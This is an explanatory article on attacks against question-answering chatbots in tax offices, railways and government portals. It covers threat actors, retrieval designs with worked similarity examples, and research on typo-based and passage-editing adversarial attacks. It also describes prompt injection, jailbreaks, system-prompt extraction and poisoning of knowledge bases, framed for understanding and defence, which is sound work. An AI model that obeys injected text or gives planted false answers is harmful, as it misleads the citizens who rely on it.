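# Attacks on question-answering chatbots in tax offices, railways and other public services

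## Who runs these chatbots and what an attacker wants from them

A question-answering chatbot is a program that answers typed questions from a fixed set of stored answers or documents, called its knowledge base. Tax offices, railways, government portals and companies use these chatbots on their websites and in their apps, mostly to reduce routine telephone enquiries. Chinese and older papers call them Q and A robots. Attacks range from typing an odd question to altering the knowledge base. What an attacker can achieve depends on which parts of the system he can reach and how the chatbot produces its answers.

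A parent who wants to stop claiming Child Benefit, a British payment to families, can ask the digital assistant of HMRC, the British tax authority. The parent types a question into a web page, which sends the text to a server. How the server produces an answer depends on the product. Chatopera's *知识库* ("Knowledge base"), the documentation of a chatbot vendor, describes a simple design. The program measures how similar the text is to each stored question and its variant wordings. If a stored question scores above a set threshold, the program sends back the answer that staff entered for it. Otherwise, the program tries its scripted dialogues and, if those fail too, shows a standard fallback reply. In newer designs, a language model writes the answer from passages that the program has looked up, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

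### The operators

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs several chatbots. In September 2023 it announced one for people who receive a notice about possibly under-reported tax, and said its chatbot technology had already served 13 million taxpayers (IRS, 2023). Another, on four pages of the IRS website, deals with unpaid tax and missing returns. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined this second chatbot for *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). The chatbot gives preprogrammed responses on set topics and contains no generative AI, meaning no model that composes new text. In March 2025 the auditors typed in 53 terms, and for 44 of them the chatbot either did not recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. It did not recognise "Debit Card", for example. The auditors also followed 206 paths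 through its menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement, some because of broken links. The IRS says it has since corrected the links and the responses.

HMRC says its assistant gives information, points people to self-service pages and, on some topics, passes them to a human adviser. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) lists its virtual assistant Alex among its uses of AI. The ATO does not count simple if-then rules as AI, according to the copy of its policy in ANU Cybernetics' *ATO AI transparency statement*, so Alex presumably uses some kind of machine learning. Indonesia's Directorate General of Taxes seems to run a simpler assistant, since its *How to Use the Virtual Assistant* advises people to type keywords instead of long sentences and to keep to one topic at a time.

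The largest usage figures come from China, where the tax authorities run a telephone, web and app service under the number 12366. The Chongqing Tax Bureau lists a website, an app and mini-programs inside WeChat and Alipay as ways to reach it. The tax authorities' slides for a meeting in Beijing, BRITACOM's *Digital Intelligence Empowers Innovative Practices in China's Tax-Related Enquiries and Guidance* (2025), report that the service handled 122 million requests in 2024 and that its chatbot, Yueyue, took nearly 60 million of them. More than 7,000 staff work from one national tax knowledge base. If Yueyue also uses it, which seems likely, one wrong entry could reach both callers and chatbot users.

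China's railways have a comparable service under the number 12306. In *Railway intelligent customer service system*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2024), who work for the national railway company and its research academy, describe a text robot and a voice menu that they added to it. They give rising labour and running costs as the reason for the project. The Beijing railway company's customer service centre now uses both tools. Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel, also has a chatbot. Britain's general government portal has GOV.UK Chat, which joined its mobile app in May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). Chinese researchers are also moving government chatbots towards language models. In *Trustworthy Government Q&A Technology Based on Large Language Model*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that neither preset knowledge bases nor small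 language models can handle the variety of enquiries a government receives. They collected 1,901 documents and 10,503 question-answer pairs to build and test a replacement.

Shanghai wants to buy a much larger collection. The municipal government's tender document, *技术需求* ("Technical requirements"), sets a price cap of 65,982,500 yuan for shared knowledge bases, AI assistants and a platform for managing them, with work running to the end of 2027. The city wants eight kinds of shared knowledge base and seven extensions, which together must cover at least 150,000 files and at least 20 departments. The users seem to be mainly officials, but they may well pass wrong answers on to the public. The accuracy target for the stored knowledge is 80 per cent, so a contractor could meet it with one item in five wrong. A false item planted on purpose would be hard to tell from the ordinary mistakes.

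### Four kinds of attacker

Every part of a chatbot takes input from outside, whether a typed question, a document or a web request. An attack works when a part uses input that it should have checked first, so it helps to sort attackers by the input they can supply.

An anonymous user can type whatever he likes into the chatbot, as often as the operator allows, but he sees only the replies. Security researchers call an attack under these conditions a black-box attack, because the attacker cannot see the chatbot's code, model or documents. He normally affects only his own conversation, but he may have some indirect influence where staff use old conversations to improve the knowledge base. Chatopera, for instance, advises its customers to review the questions that ended in a fallback reply and write new question-answer pairs for them. A determined user could get topics into that review, though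 an employee would still write the answers. An anonymous user may also see more than the operator intended, without any skill. TIGTA's auditors found that the IRS chatbot answered some unrecognised terms with computer programming code.

Someone who can publish a page that the chatbot reads is in a stronger position, since his text may turn up in answers to other people. An outsider can do a great deal if the chatbot takes in public comments, forum posts or pages from the open web, but very little if it reads only the agency's own reviewed pages.

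People with editing or supplier access can change the stored answers directly. They include the agency's own editors, the contractor who loads the documents, and anyone who has stolen a password from either. This group is large because agencies often rely on suppliers to help run their chatbots. The IRS has to send its vendor a formal change request to add a search box to the Spanish version of its collection chatbot. In Shanghai the contractor will build both the software and the knowledge bases, and the required 150,000 files are far too many for one editor to read.

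Some attackers target the website itself and may have no interest in how the chatbot handles language. A chat window is web software, with sessions, stored conversations and a connection to a server, and it can have the same faults as any other web page. An attack is more serious where the chatbot leads to a conversation with a human, because an intruder who got into that conversation could reach much more than stock answers. At the end of an IRS chatbot session, for example, a taxpayer can move to a live chat, prove their identity, and have an employee discuss their account or set up a payment plan.

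### What they want

The most damaging aim is to make the chatbot give other people wrong answers. An attacker might want taxpayers to miss a deadline, or to follow a false link and pay him instead of the tax office. Typing into the text box is rarely enough, because he has to change something that users share, usually the knowledge base or the web page.

An embarrassing answer is easier to get, because the attacker needs only one conversation and a screenshot. The attacker gets the chatbot to insult its operator or promise something absurd, then publicises the screenshot, which many customers may see even though the chatbot gave the answer only to the attacker. Attempts to make a chatbot produce what its operator has forbidden are called jailbreaks.

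Some attackers want hidden information, such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the language model), internal documents loaded by mistake, or other people's conversations. HMRC asks users not to include personal information when they chat with its assistant. This limits what an attacker could find, but only if users comply.

An attacker may have the more modest goal of using the model for free. Language models cost money to run, so a person who gets a railway's chatbot to write his essays does so at the railway's expense. Lastly, an attacker may want to stop the chatbot from working, for example by flooding it with requests in the week before a tax filing deadline.

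These aims do not all apply to every chatbot. The IRS collection chatbot has no language model, so nobody can talk it into writing an essay or revealing a system prompt. Its weak points are its stored answers, its term matching and the website. Adding a language model makes a chatbot's answers more flexible but also exposes it to more attacks. The main one is prompt injection, in which the model treats text from a user or a retrieved document as an instruction and obeys it. In *Prompt Injections* (2026), the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, warned state and local governments that this threat is likely to grow as they adopt the technology. It reported that attackers are already testing such injections to steal sensitive information, break into networks and disrupt the models. CIS drew on published reports, so its account is better evidence of what attackers are trying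 than of how often they succeed against public agencies.

### Why a wrong answer does harm

Many of these chatbots can only display text, but a wrong answer can still cost people money because they act on what they read. TIGTA warned that inaccurate or insufficient information could lead taxpayers to file inaccurate returns. The operators also steer people away from the telephone, where a member of staff might have caught the mistake. The IRS set up its chat service partly for this purpose, and Australia's ATO suggested in *Digital self-help tools the quickest way to get answers this tax time* (2023) that callers might do better not to wait in a queue.

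A false answer does more harm when a chatbot handles many requests. Yueyue handles 60 million a year, or about 160,000 a day. A false answer given in only one of every 10,000 requests would still reach some 6,000 people a year. It might also go uncorrected for a long time. The IRS chatbot ends some sessions by asking whether the information was helpful, but IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collect nor review the replies.

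The best-known ruling on who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

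To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the $979.48 it calculated the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

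The Air Canada decision supports only limited conclusions. It came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today pointed out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The tribunal also based the duty of care on the airline's commercial relationship with its customer, which a tax office does not have with a taxpayer. In addition, no one had tampered with Air Canada's chatbot. If someone had, the outcome would probably have depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care to prevent or notice the tampering. A user who tricks a chatbot into promising him a discount has a much weaker claim, since he can hardly argue that he reasonably relied on the promise.

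### Testing and entry points

Much of what the public knows about these attacks comes from tests. Some are run by red teams, groups of testers who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Others are run by researchers, who build copies of chatbots and attack those. Both groups usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the chatbot gives the result the attacker wanted. The rate means little unless the report also defines success. For example, the IRS chatbot failed on 83 per cent of the auditors' terms when nobody was attacking it, so a tester who counted every unhelpful reply as a success would have measured a rate of 83 per cent on those terms without any attack.

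| Part of the system | Who can reach it | What the system wrongly trusts | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Anonymous user | The typed wording, as a guide to the right stored answer | A wrong answer or none |
| The user's instructions | Anonymous user, if the chatbot has a language model | A user's text, as if it came from the operator | Embarrassing text, leaked instructions, free use of the model |
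| The stored documents | Page publisher, editor, supplier | Whatever the knowledge base contains | Wrong answers for everyone who asks |
| The structured facts, such as rates and deadlines | Editor, supplier, or the publisher of a source page | Each stored fact, without a check against its source | The same error in many answers |
| The web software | Website attacker | Web requests and text that it should have checked | Stolen conversations, altered answers, a chatbot that stops working |

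## How a chatbot finds and words its answer

The four main designs for question-answering chatbots are matching against stored questions, extracting text from documents, looking up structured facts, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They differ in what the program compares with the user's question and in who or what wrote the answer. These differences largely determine which mistakes a chatbot can make, and so what an attacker can make it do.

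### Matching against stored questions

In the simplest design, staff write the questions and answers in advance. Each entry in the knowledge base has a standard question, such as "What is the deadline for filing a return?", some alternative phrasings and one answer. The program uses a synonym list to treat words such as "deadline" and "due date" as the same. It scores each entry for similarity to the user's question and gives the answer from the highest-scoring entry, or a fallback reply if no score is above the threshold. The component that finds the most similar stored items is called the retriever.

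Chatopera recommends this design for questions with a fixed answer, such as how many continents there are. For a question like "How is the stock market doing today?", its customers have to write a scripted dialogue instead.

There are several ways to calculate the score. A common one counts the words that two questions share and gives more weight to rare words. On a tax website, "deadline" reveals more about what a person wants than "return", which turns up everywhere. The usual weighting is TF-IDF, short for term frequency-inverse document frequency:

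w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here t is a word and d is a text, in this case one stored question. The weight of the word in that text is w(t, d), and tf(t, d) is how many times the word occurs there. N is the number of stored texts, and df(t) is how many of them contain the word. A word that occurs in every text has a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Each question thus becomes a list of weights, one per word. The program compares two lists by their cosine similarity:

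cos(q, d) = Σ w(t, q) × w(t, d) / (√Σ w(t, q)² × √Σ w(t, d)²)

The user's question is q, and each sum (Σ) runs over all the words t. The top line multiplies the two weights of each shared word and adds the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that a long stored question does not score higher just because it has more words. With TF-IDF weights, the result ranges from 0, for questions with no weighted words in common, to 1, for questions with the same words in the same proportions.

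### A worked example

Suppose a tax office has 1,000 stored questions. The words "return" and "file" each appear in 100 of them, so each has a weight of log₁₀(1,000 / 100) = 1. The words "deadline", "penalty", "late", "paper", "self-employed" and "extend" each appear in 10, so each has a weight of 2. The program ignores common words such as "what" and "my", and treats "filing" as "file".

A user types, "I'm self-employed. What is the deadline for my return?" The weights are 2 for "self-employed", 2 for "deadline" and 1 for "return", so the length of this list of weights is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The stored question about the filing deadline has weights of 2 for "deadline", 1 for "file" and 1 for "return", and its length is √6, or about 2.45. The two questions share "deadline" and "return", so the top line of the fraction is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and the score is 5 / (3 × 2.45) = 0.68. The other two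 stored questions in the table share only "return" with the user's question.

| Stored question | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What is the deadline for filing a return? | deadline, return | 0.68 |
| How do I file a paper return? | return | 0.14 |
| What is the penalty for filing a return late? | return | 0.11 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the program accepts the deadline entry and sends the right answer.

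Another user then asks, "Can I extend the deadline for filing my return?" The knowledge base has no entry on this; the ten stored questions that contain "extend" are all about payment plans. The closest match is again the deadline entry, which shares three words with the question and scores 6 / (3.16 × 2.45) = 0.77, so the user gets a date instead of an answer about extensions. This wrong match scores higher than the right match did for the self-employed user, so no threshold can reject the wrong match and accept the right one.

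| Threshold | Self-employed user (0.68) | User who wants an extension (0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| 0.70 | Fallback reply | Wrong answer |
| 0.80 | Fallback reply | Fallback reply |

A better fix is to add "What is the deadline for a self-employed return?" to the deadline entry as an alternative phrasing. The self-employed user's question now scores 1, while the extension question still scores 0.77. With a threshold of 0.80, the chatbot answers the first user and gives the second a fallback reply, which is the best it can do until somebody writes an entry on extensions.

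Words that are missing from the knowledge base can cause worse trouble. *Neural Arabic Question Answering* (2019) describes a retriever that weights the words of a question using only the vocabulary of the stored documents, so it ignores any word that none of them contains. If the tax office's program worked this way and no stored question contained "extend", the extension question would score a perfect 1 against the deadline entry, and no threshold could stop the wrong answer.

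### Matching by meaning

Counting words fails when two people use different words for the same thing. Many newer products therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The cosine formula still applies, with these numbers in place of the word weights. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, describes its version as a map on which every concept has an address with 500 parts. The message "My account is locked" can lie near an article on resetting passwords, although the two may share no words.

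A chatbot that uses embeddings still needs a threshold. Zendesk says that a higher one gives users fewer irrelevant articles but leaves more questions with no suggestion. Zendesk's developers set one threshold for all customers, so an agency that buys the product cannot choose how cautious its chatbot should be. If the chatbot keeps suggesting the wrong article, Zendesk advises customers to rewrite the article's title and first 75 words. The model does not learn from users' feedback, so an attacker cannot change the suggestions by repeatedly marking good articles as unhelpful.

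A chatbot that returns only stored answers cannot invent text, whether it compares words or embeddings. It can still return the wrong entry, refuse a question that its knowledge base covers, or repeat a stored answer that was already wrong or out of date. Wang and colleagues, who built the Chinese prototype for government enquiries, give an example of a wrong entry. A user from a registered poor rural household asks what financial help is available for a son starting senior high school. The matching system offers links about medical aid, adult training schools and payments to small businesses, which may be accurate but don't answer the question.

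### Extracting an answer from documents

Writing entries by hand takes time, and no agency can foresee every question. Retrieve-and-read systems search ordinary documents instead and copy out a short piece of text as the answer. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known example, DrQA, which answers factual questions from Wikipedia. Its retriever finds articles, and its reader finds the answer inside them.

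The retriever uses TF-IDF to compare the question with more than five million articles. It counts pairs of neighbouring words, so word order somewhat affects the score. It passes the five highest-ranked articles to the reader. Researchers call the number of items passed on k and the items themselves the top-k, so in DrQA k is 5. A larger k makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but it also gives the reader more irrelevant text. The team also tried BM25, a relative of TF-IDF that gives less credit for repeated words and corrects for document length, but it did worse.

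The reader is a neural network that goes through the articles paragraph by paragraph. It represents each word by a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning, its part of speech, whether it also occurs in the question, and how close it is in meaning to the question's words. The last of these lets "car" match "vehicle". The network turns the whole question into a list of numbers too. It then estimates how likely each word is to be the start or the end of the answer:

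P_start(i) ∝ exp(p_i W_s q)

P_end(i) ∝ exp(p_i W_e q)

In these formulas p_i is the list for the word at position i, and q is the list for the question. W_s and W_e are tables of weights that the network learns from training examples, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The program looks for a start i and an end j, no more than 15 words apart, that make P_start(i) × P_end(j) as large as possible. To compare candidates from different paragraphs, it uses the exponentials without converting them to probabilities. It returns the words from i to j exactly as they appear in the article. If asked how many provinces the Ottoman Empire had in the 17th century, it should return "32".

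The team tested DrQA on SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about particular Wikipedia paragraphs. When the reader was given the right paragraph, its answer exactly matched the expected one for 69.5 per cent of questions. This fell to 49.4 per cent when it was given the right article but had to find the paragraph, and to 27.1 per cent when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. Part of the loss comes from the retriever, whose five articles contained the answer for 77.8 per cent of questions, leaving the reader little chance on the rest. The team attributes many of the remaining errors to sentences that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Training on more kinds of question raised the all-Wikipedia result only to 29.8 per cent.

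The test was harder than real use in one respect: some of its questions are ambiguous without the paragraph that inspired them. The figures are too old to show how accurate current systems are, but they show how errors accumulate when one component depends on another, which also applies to newer designs.

DrQA can only answer with a phrase copied from its documents. It can copy the wrong phrase, or the right phrase from the wrong context, such as last year's deadline from an archived page. It has no fallback reply, so it returns the best phrase it can find even when none of the documents contains an answer. Both of its components rely heavily on similarity between the words of the question and those of the text. When the team removed the two features that measure this similarity from the reader component, its score for partial matches on SQuAD fell from 78.8 to 59.4. Misspelled questions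 are therefore a promising way to attack DrQA.

### Looking up structured facts

An agency can also store its rates, dates and rules as separate facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "self-employed return, due on, 31 January". A collection of these triples is called a knowledge graph. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) writes a triple as (e, r, e′), where e and e′ are entities (the things the facts are about) and r is the relation between them.

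To answer a question, the program first works out which entities the user means and finds them in the graph, a step called entity linking. It then matches the rest of the question to a relation, follows that relation and returns the entity at the other end, often inside a ready-made sentence. Many questions require the program to follow several relations. If a user asks which office hears appeals against the penalty for a late return, the program goes from "late return" to the penalty it incurs, and from that penalty to the office that hears the appeal.

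The program can only return what the graph holds, so it cannot make up a date, but it may still return a precise date that is wrong. It may link the question to a benefit with a similar name, or follow the relation for paying a tax when the user asked about filing a return. *Search-on-Graph-R1* assumes that something else has already done the entity linking, so its method starts after the first of these errors would occur.

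Missing facts are another weakness of knowledge graphs. Chen and colleagues, the DrQA team, gave the graphs' incompleteness and restriction to predefined relations as a reason for going back to ordinary text. If a graph has a relation for deadlines but none for exceptions, a chatbot cannot use it to tell a user that the deadline does not apply to him. Many questions may also depend on the same triple, so a single false triple about a penalty could spoil the answers about its amount, its due date and how to appeal.

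### Writing an answer from retrieved passages

The first three designs can give rather stiff replies, since they return text or facts as they were stored. In RAG, a language model writes a new answer for each question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. The method combines what the model learned in training with a separate store of text that it can search. They found that it produced more specific and more factual language than a comparable model without the store.

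Governments have practical reasons to use RAG. In *A new chapter in smart governance*, published by the University of Hong Kong's business school, Chen Hailiang and Yu Miao point out that a model on its own may state falsehoods with confidence or give an outdated policy. They say RAG takes far less time, computing power and money than training the model further. An agency can update the chatbot by replacing a document, so an attacker who replaces one can also change the answers without touching the model.

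Before anyone asks a question, a program divides the documents into passages, calculates an embedding for each passage and stores both. When a question arrives, the retriever calculates its embedding, compares it with the stored ones by cosine similarity and selects the top-k passages. The software then combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the selected passages and the question into one long text, usually called a prompt. The language model reads this text and writes the reply.

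Some systems also ask the model to name its sources. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) sets up such a task for Diavgeia, the public collection of Greek government decisions. The program has to retrieve a small set of decisions, gather evidence from their text and accompanying data, and write an answer that cites each decision's code so that users can look up the original. One sample question asks how much money went to contracts in January 2024. This is difficult for RAG because a month's contracts may be spread over far more decisions than the retriever passes on. A total calculated from only a few of them would look just as official as the correct one.

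*XGRAG* (2026) gives an example of the rules that operators write in a system prompt. They tell the model to say when it does not know the answer, to make nothing up and to leave out anything that the knowledge base did not provide. Such rules probably help, but prompt injection is still possible because the model receives them as text in the same prompt as the passages and the question, and no separate program forces it to comply.

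A RAG chatbot can make every retrieval error of the older designs, and it can also make errors when it writes the answer. It can misread a passage, join parts of two passages that do not belong together, or fill a gap with something from its training. It can also refuse when it should answer. *Pre-answering and retrieval filtering* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) prints answers from several RAG systems next to reference answers, which makes some of these errors easy to see.

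When asked how a piezoelectric accelerometer, a vibration sensor, works, one system starts correctly but then brings in electromagnetic induction and a magnetic sensor, neither of which is in the reference answer. The same system describes a drug as partly soluble in alcohol, but the drug is very slightly soluble according to the reference answer. When asked how to measure the wave impedance of a railway track, a plain RAG system replies that it cannot answer from the information it has, while a more elaborate system gives the expected method. The samples are too few to show how common each error is, and the researchers may have chosen them to show their own system at its best.

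Mixing old and new rules is a particular risk for public services. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), who work for a Chinese power company, argue in *Retrieval-augmented generation integrated with policy dynamic evolution mechanism for intelligent Q&A system* that ordinary RAG cannot follow how policies change. A passage from last year's tax guide and one from this year's may have almost identical embeddings. If the retriever selects both, the model has to work out which is in force, and a passage cut from the middle of a document may not include the date.

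### How current systems combine the designs

The prototype by Wang and colleagues uses a language model both to interpret the question and to write the answer. Before searching, the model extracts three to five official keywords from the user's wording and describes what the user wants. For the question about financial help for a son at senior high school, it produces terms such as "education aid" and "registered poor household". The retriever compares the embedding of these keywords with those of the stored passages, which are 250 characters long and overlap by 50. It passes the three most similar passages to the model, which uses them, the keywords and the description of the user's aim to write an answer.

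The team tested the prototype on 220 questions in everyday language and measured the results with BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The language model alone scored 64.60. When the team added a search that used the question as the user had typed it, the score fell to 64.16. They attribute the drop to the gap between everyday and official wording, which led the retriever to irrelevant passages. When the search also used the keywords and the stated aim, the score rose to 67.31. On 220 questions in official language, the search raised the score from 66.43 to 67.15 even without the keywords. The results suggest that a poor search can produce worse answers than no search, but the differences are small, and an answer close in meaning to the reference can still contain the wrong date.

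The prototype failed on broad questions that needed more than three passages and on questions that combined several topics. Splitting documents into passages of fixed length can also separate a rule from its details.

In the system by Huang and colleagues, a language model uses a knowledge graph of the subject to draft an answer before the search begins. The retriever then searches with both the question and the draft, and a smaller model scores each passage for relevance and discards those below a threshold. The team tested the system on 635 question-answer pairs about rail transit, apparently aimed at engineers rather than passengers. It answered 83.9 per cent correctly, against 73.7 per cent for a plain RAG system. When the team removed part of the graph, the figure fell to 82.1 per cent, so the system could cope with some missing facts.

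Most of the gain seems to come from the draft, which is the model's guess at the answer, since a version that only filtered passages reached 75.4 per cent. The draft may also be a weak point, because a false fact in the graph could lead the search towards passages that appear to confirm it. The team removed facts from the graph but did not report a test with false ones.

Their results also show how much a threshold matters in such a system. The table gives F1, a measure of agreement with the reference answers, for three of the thresholds they tried on the rail questions.

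| Relevance threshold | F1 on rail questions (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 75.8 |
| 0.60 | 80.4 |
| 0.80 | 75.1 |

A low threshold lets irrelevant passages through, and a high one discards useful ones. On a set of medical questions, the best threshold was 0.70, with an F1 of 76.8 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowered F1 to 58.4 per cent. Operators therefore have to test a threshold on their own documents rather than copy one from another chatbot.

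Other systems give the language model triples instead of passages to write from. In *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026), a program selects the triples that share the most words with the question. If the question mentions several entities, the program adds the shortest paths between them in the graph. The language model must answer from this material alone, list the triples it used, and state which parts of the question they do not cover. An auditor could check such an answer fact by fact, although the model may still misstate a triple it cites.

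Each feature added to a chatbot can also give outsiders a new way to attack it. *Government affairs hotline question answering system based on knowledge-enhanced large language model* (Xiong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGovt, which separates enquiries from complaints, uses summaries of past dialogue in its search, re-ranks the results and checks whether they are good enough. It also searches the web for knowledge from other fields. The team reports that the retrieved material supported the answers 24.6 per cent better than in a traditional RAG system. Anyone who can publish a web page could try to influence the answers through the web search. Outsiders could also do this through the dialogue summaries if these cover other people's conversations.

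Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their prototype to withstand malicious questions, which could make both the interpretation and the search fail. They suggest using the threshold from the older matching systems, so that the model refuses to answer if no stored passage is similar enough to the question, but they have not tested this. The threshold might block a request for an essay from a tax chatbot, since the knowledge base would hold nothing similar. It would do little against a planted document, because the similarity score measures whether a passage is on the right topic, not whether it is true.

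## Misspelled and reworded questions that break the match

An anonymous user controls only what they type, but a single wrong letter can produce a wrong answer. The retriever compares the typed text with the stored text without correcting the spelling, so a misspelling can lower the score of the right entry or raise the score of a wrong one.

The imaginary tax office with 1,000 stored questions shows both effects. Suppose a user types "What is the deadlin for filing my return?" and the program ignores words it does not know. Only "file" and "return" remain, each with a weight of 1. The deadline entry's score falls from 1 to 2 / (1.41 × 2.45) = 0.58, just under the threshold of 0.60, so the user gets a fallback reply. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the entry on paper returns also scores 0.58.

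A typo that produces another word is worse. The program treats "due date" as "deadline", but a user types "due late". If "due" on its own has no weight, the question scores 0.77 against "What is the penalty for filing a return late?" and only 0.33 against the deadline entry, so the chatbot sends the user an answer about penalties.

Programs that compare embeddings can fail on the same typos for a different reason. The model usually splits an unfamiliar word into fragments, and the fragments of "deadlin" may carry little of the meaning of "deadline". Since the embedding represents the whole question, one misspelled word can shift the entire embedding.

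### Tests on question-answering robots in 2019 and 2020

Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2019) described *Robustness Analysis on Natural Language Processing Based AI Q&A Robots* as the first study on the subject. They mention the chatbots of China's railways and tax bureaus as examples of public use, but they ran their typo tests on Apple's assistant Siri and Microsoft's chatbot Zo. They asked both chatbots questions from three public collections and kept the ones that each answered correctly. They then asked those questions again after replacing letters at random or swapping a word for one with a similar spelling.

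| Question collection | Siri still correct (%) | Zo still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 36.6 | 73.7 |
| CuratedTREC | 42.6 | 68.9 |
| WikiMovies-10k | 35.3 | 69.2 |

Siri lost more than half of its correct answers and Zo lost roughly 30 per cent. These figures probably overstate the weakness, since some of the changes altered the meaning of the question. One change turned a question about the density of gold into one about its destiny, and Siri reasonably found no answer. Another changed "play" to "pray" in a question about which team the basketball player Allen Iverson played for. Siri listed four teams, including the right one, but the researchers still presented this as a failure.

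Two members of the team then helped to automate the method. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *DPAEG*, describe a program that generates altered questions for testing any question-answering robot from outside. The name stands for "dependency parse-based adversarial examples generation". An adversarial example is an input altered to make a program fail, and a dependency parse shows which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others.

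DPAEG uses the parse to extract the keywords from a question. In "What is the deadline for filing a return?", these would presumably include "deadline" and "return" but not "what" or "the". It then generates typos of each keyword, finds words with a similar spelling, and puts both into the original question to produce many altered versions. This is a black-box attack because the tester only needs to send questions and read the replies.

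The team tried DPAEG on Google Assistant and on DrQA, the system that copies short answers out of Wikipedia. The paper's abstract reports a high success rate on both but gives no figure. DrQA's list of top-k candidate answers also contained fewer correct answers and ranked them lower, which would have made it harder for a program to pick a correct one from the list. The researchers also showed the altered questions to people of different ages, genders and mother tongues, who could understand most of them. Failures on the rest are weaker evidence of a flaw in the chatbot, because people couldn't understand those questions either.

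These results are now mainly of historical interest. DrQA dates from 2017, and neither the 2019 nor the 2020 tests covered a chatbot that writes its answers from retrieved passages.

### Changing the passage instead of the question

A more recent attack leaves the question alone and replaces words in the passage from which the model has to answer. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Deceiving question-answering models*, call it QA-Attack. It ranks the words of the passage in two ways. One ranking uses attention scores, which show how strongly a model links each word of the passage to the question and the answer. The other removes each word in turn and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

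I_i = log P(a | q, C) − log P(a | q, C \ c_i)

Here a is the answer, q is the question and C is the passage. C \ c_i is the passage without its i-th word, and P is the probability the model assigns to the answer. A high I_i means that the answer depends heavily on that word.

QA-Attack puts both rankings on the same scale, adds them and selects the five highest-scoring words. It uses a language model called BERT to generate two replacements for each word. It then tests the replacements and keeps the altered passage that changes the question-answering model's answer by the widest margin.

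The team attacked three models on seven datasets, which covered Wikipedia, news, stories, medical records, financial reports and yes/no questions. The T5 model's F1 score fell from 88.9 to 4.7 on the SQuAD 1.1 questions about Wikipedia, and from 85.2 to 8.6 on the yes/no questions. The attack was less effective on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. LongT5, a model for long texts, still scored 27.1 on that dataset, down from 83.2.

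There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. For T5 on SQuAD 1.1, the paper reports an exact-match rate of 5.68 per cent but an F1 of 4.67. An exact match earns full marks on F1, so by the usual definitions F1 cannot be lower than the exact-match rate. The researchers also did not ask people whether the altered passages kept their meaning. They note that changing "always" to "sometimes" can reverse the right answer to a yes/no question, in which case the model may have read the new passage correctly.

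QA-Attack also needs more access than an anonymous user has. The attacker must be able to edit the passage, and must either see the model's probabilities or prepare the passage on another model and hope that it works on the real one. In the team's tests, passages prepared on one model lowered other models' scores. For a tax office, the risk therefore comes from editors, suppliers and publishers of source pages rather than from people typing questions into the chatbot.

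### What current systems still get wrong

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that misspelled and reworded questions still cause RAG systems to miss many answers they would otherwise get right. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested two embedding retrievers and nine language models. They rewrote 5,000 questions from each of four collections in several ways. In one test, they gave each word a 20 per cent chance of a typo. In another, they translated questions into Afrikaans and back, which somewhat resembles what happens when a user relies on a translation tool.

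The table shows how many correct answers the systems lost, averaged over the nine models using the better of the two retrievers. PopQA contains tidy factual questions, while Natural Questions contains questions from real Google searches.

| Change to the question | Loss on PopQA (%) | Loss on Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 33.9 | 26.6 |
| Typos | 20.6 | 10.1 |
| Harder to read | 18.2 | 15.2 |
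| Less formal | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| More polite | 8.6 | 4.7 |

Translation did more damage than typos, perhaps partly because it can garble names. In one question, the ship HMS Blankney came back as HMS Blankey. The researchers checked 250 rewritten questions by hand and found that about 95 per cent still had the same answer, so changes of meaning explain only a small part of the losses. They did not test dialect but suggest it for later work.

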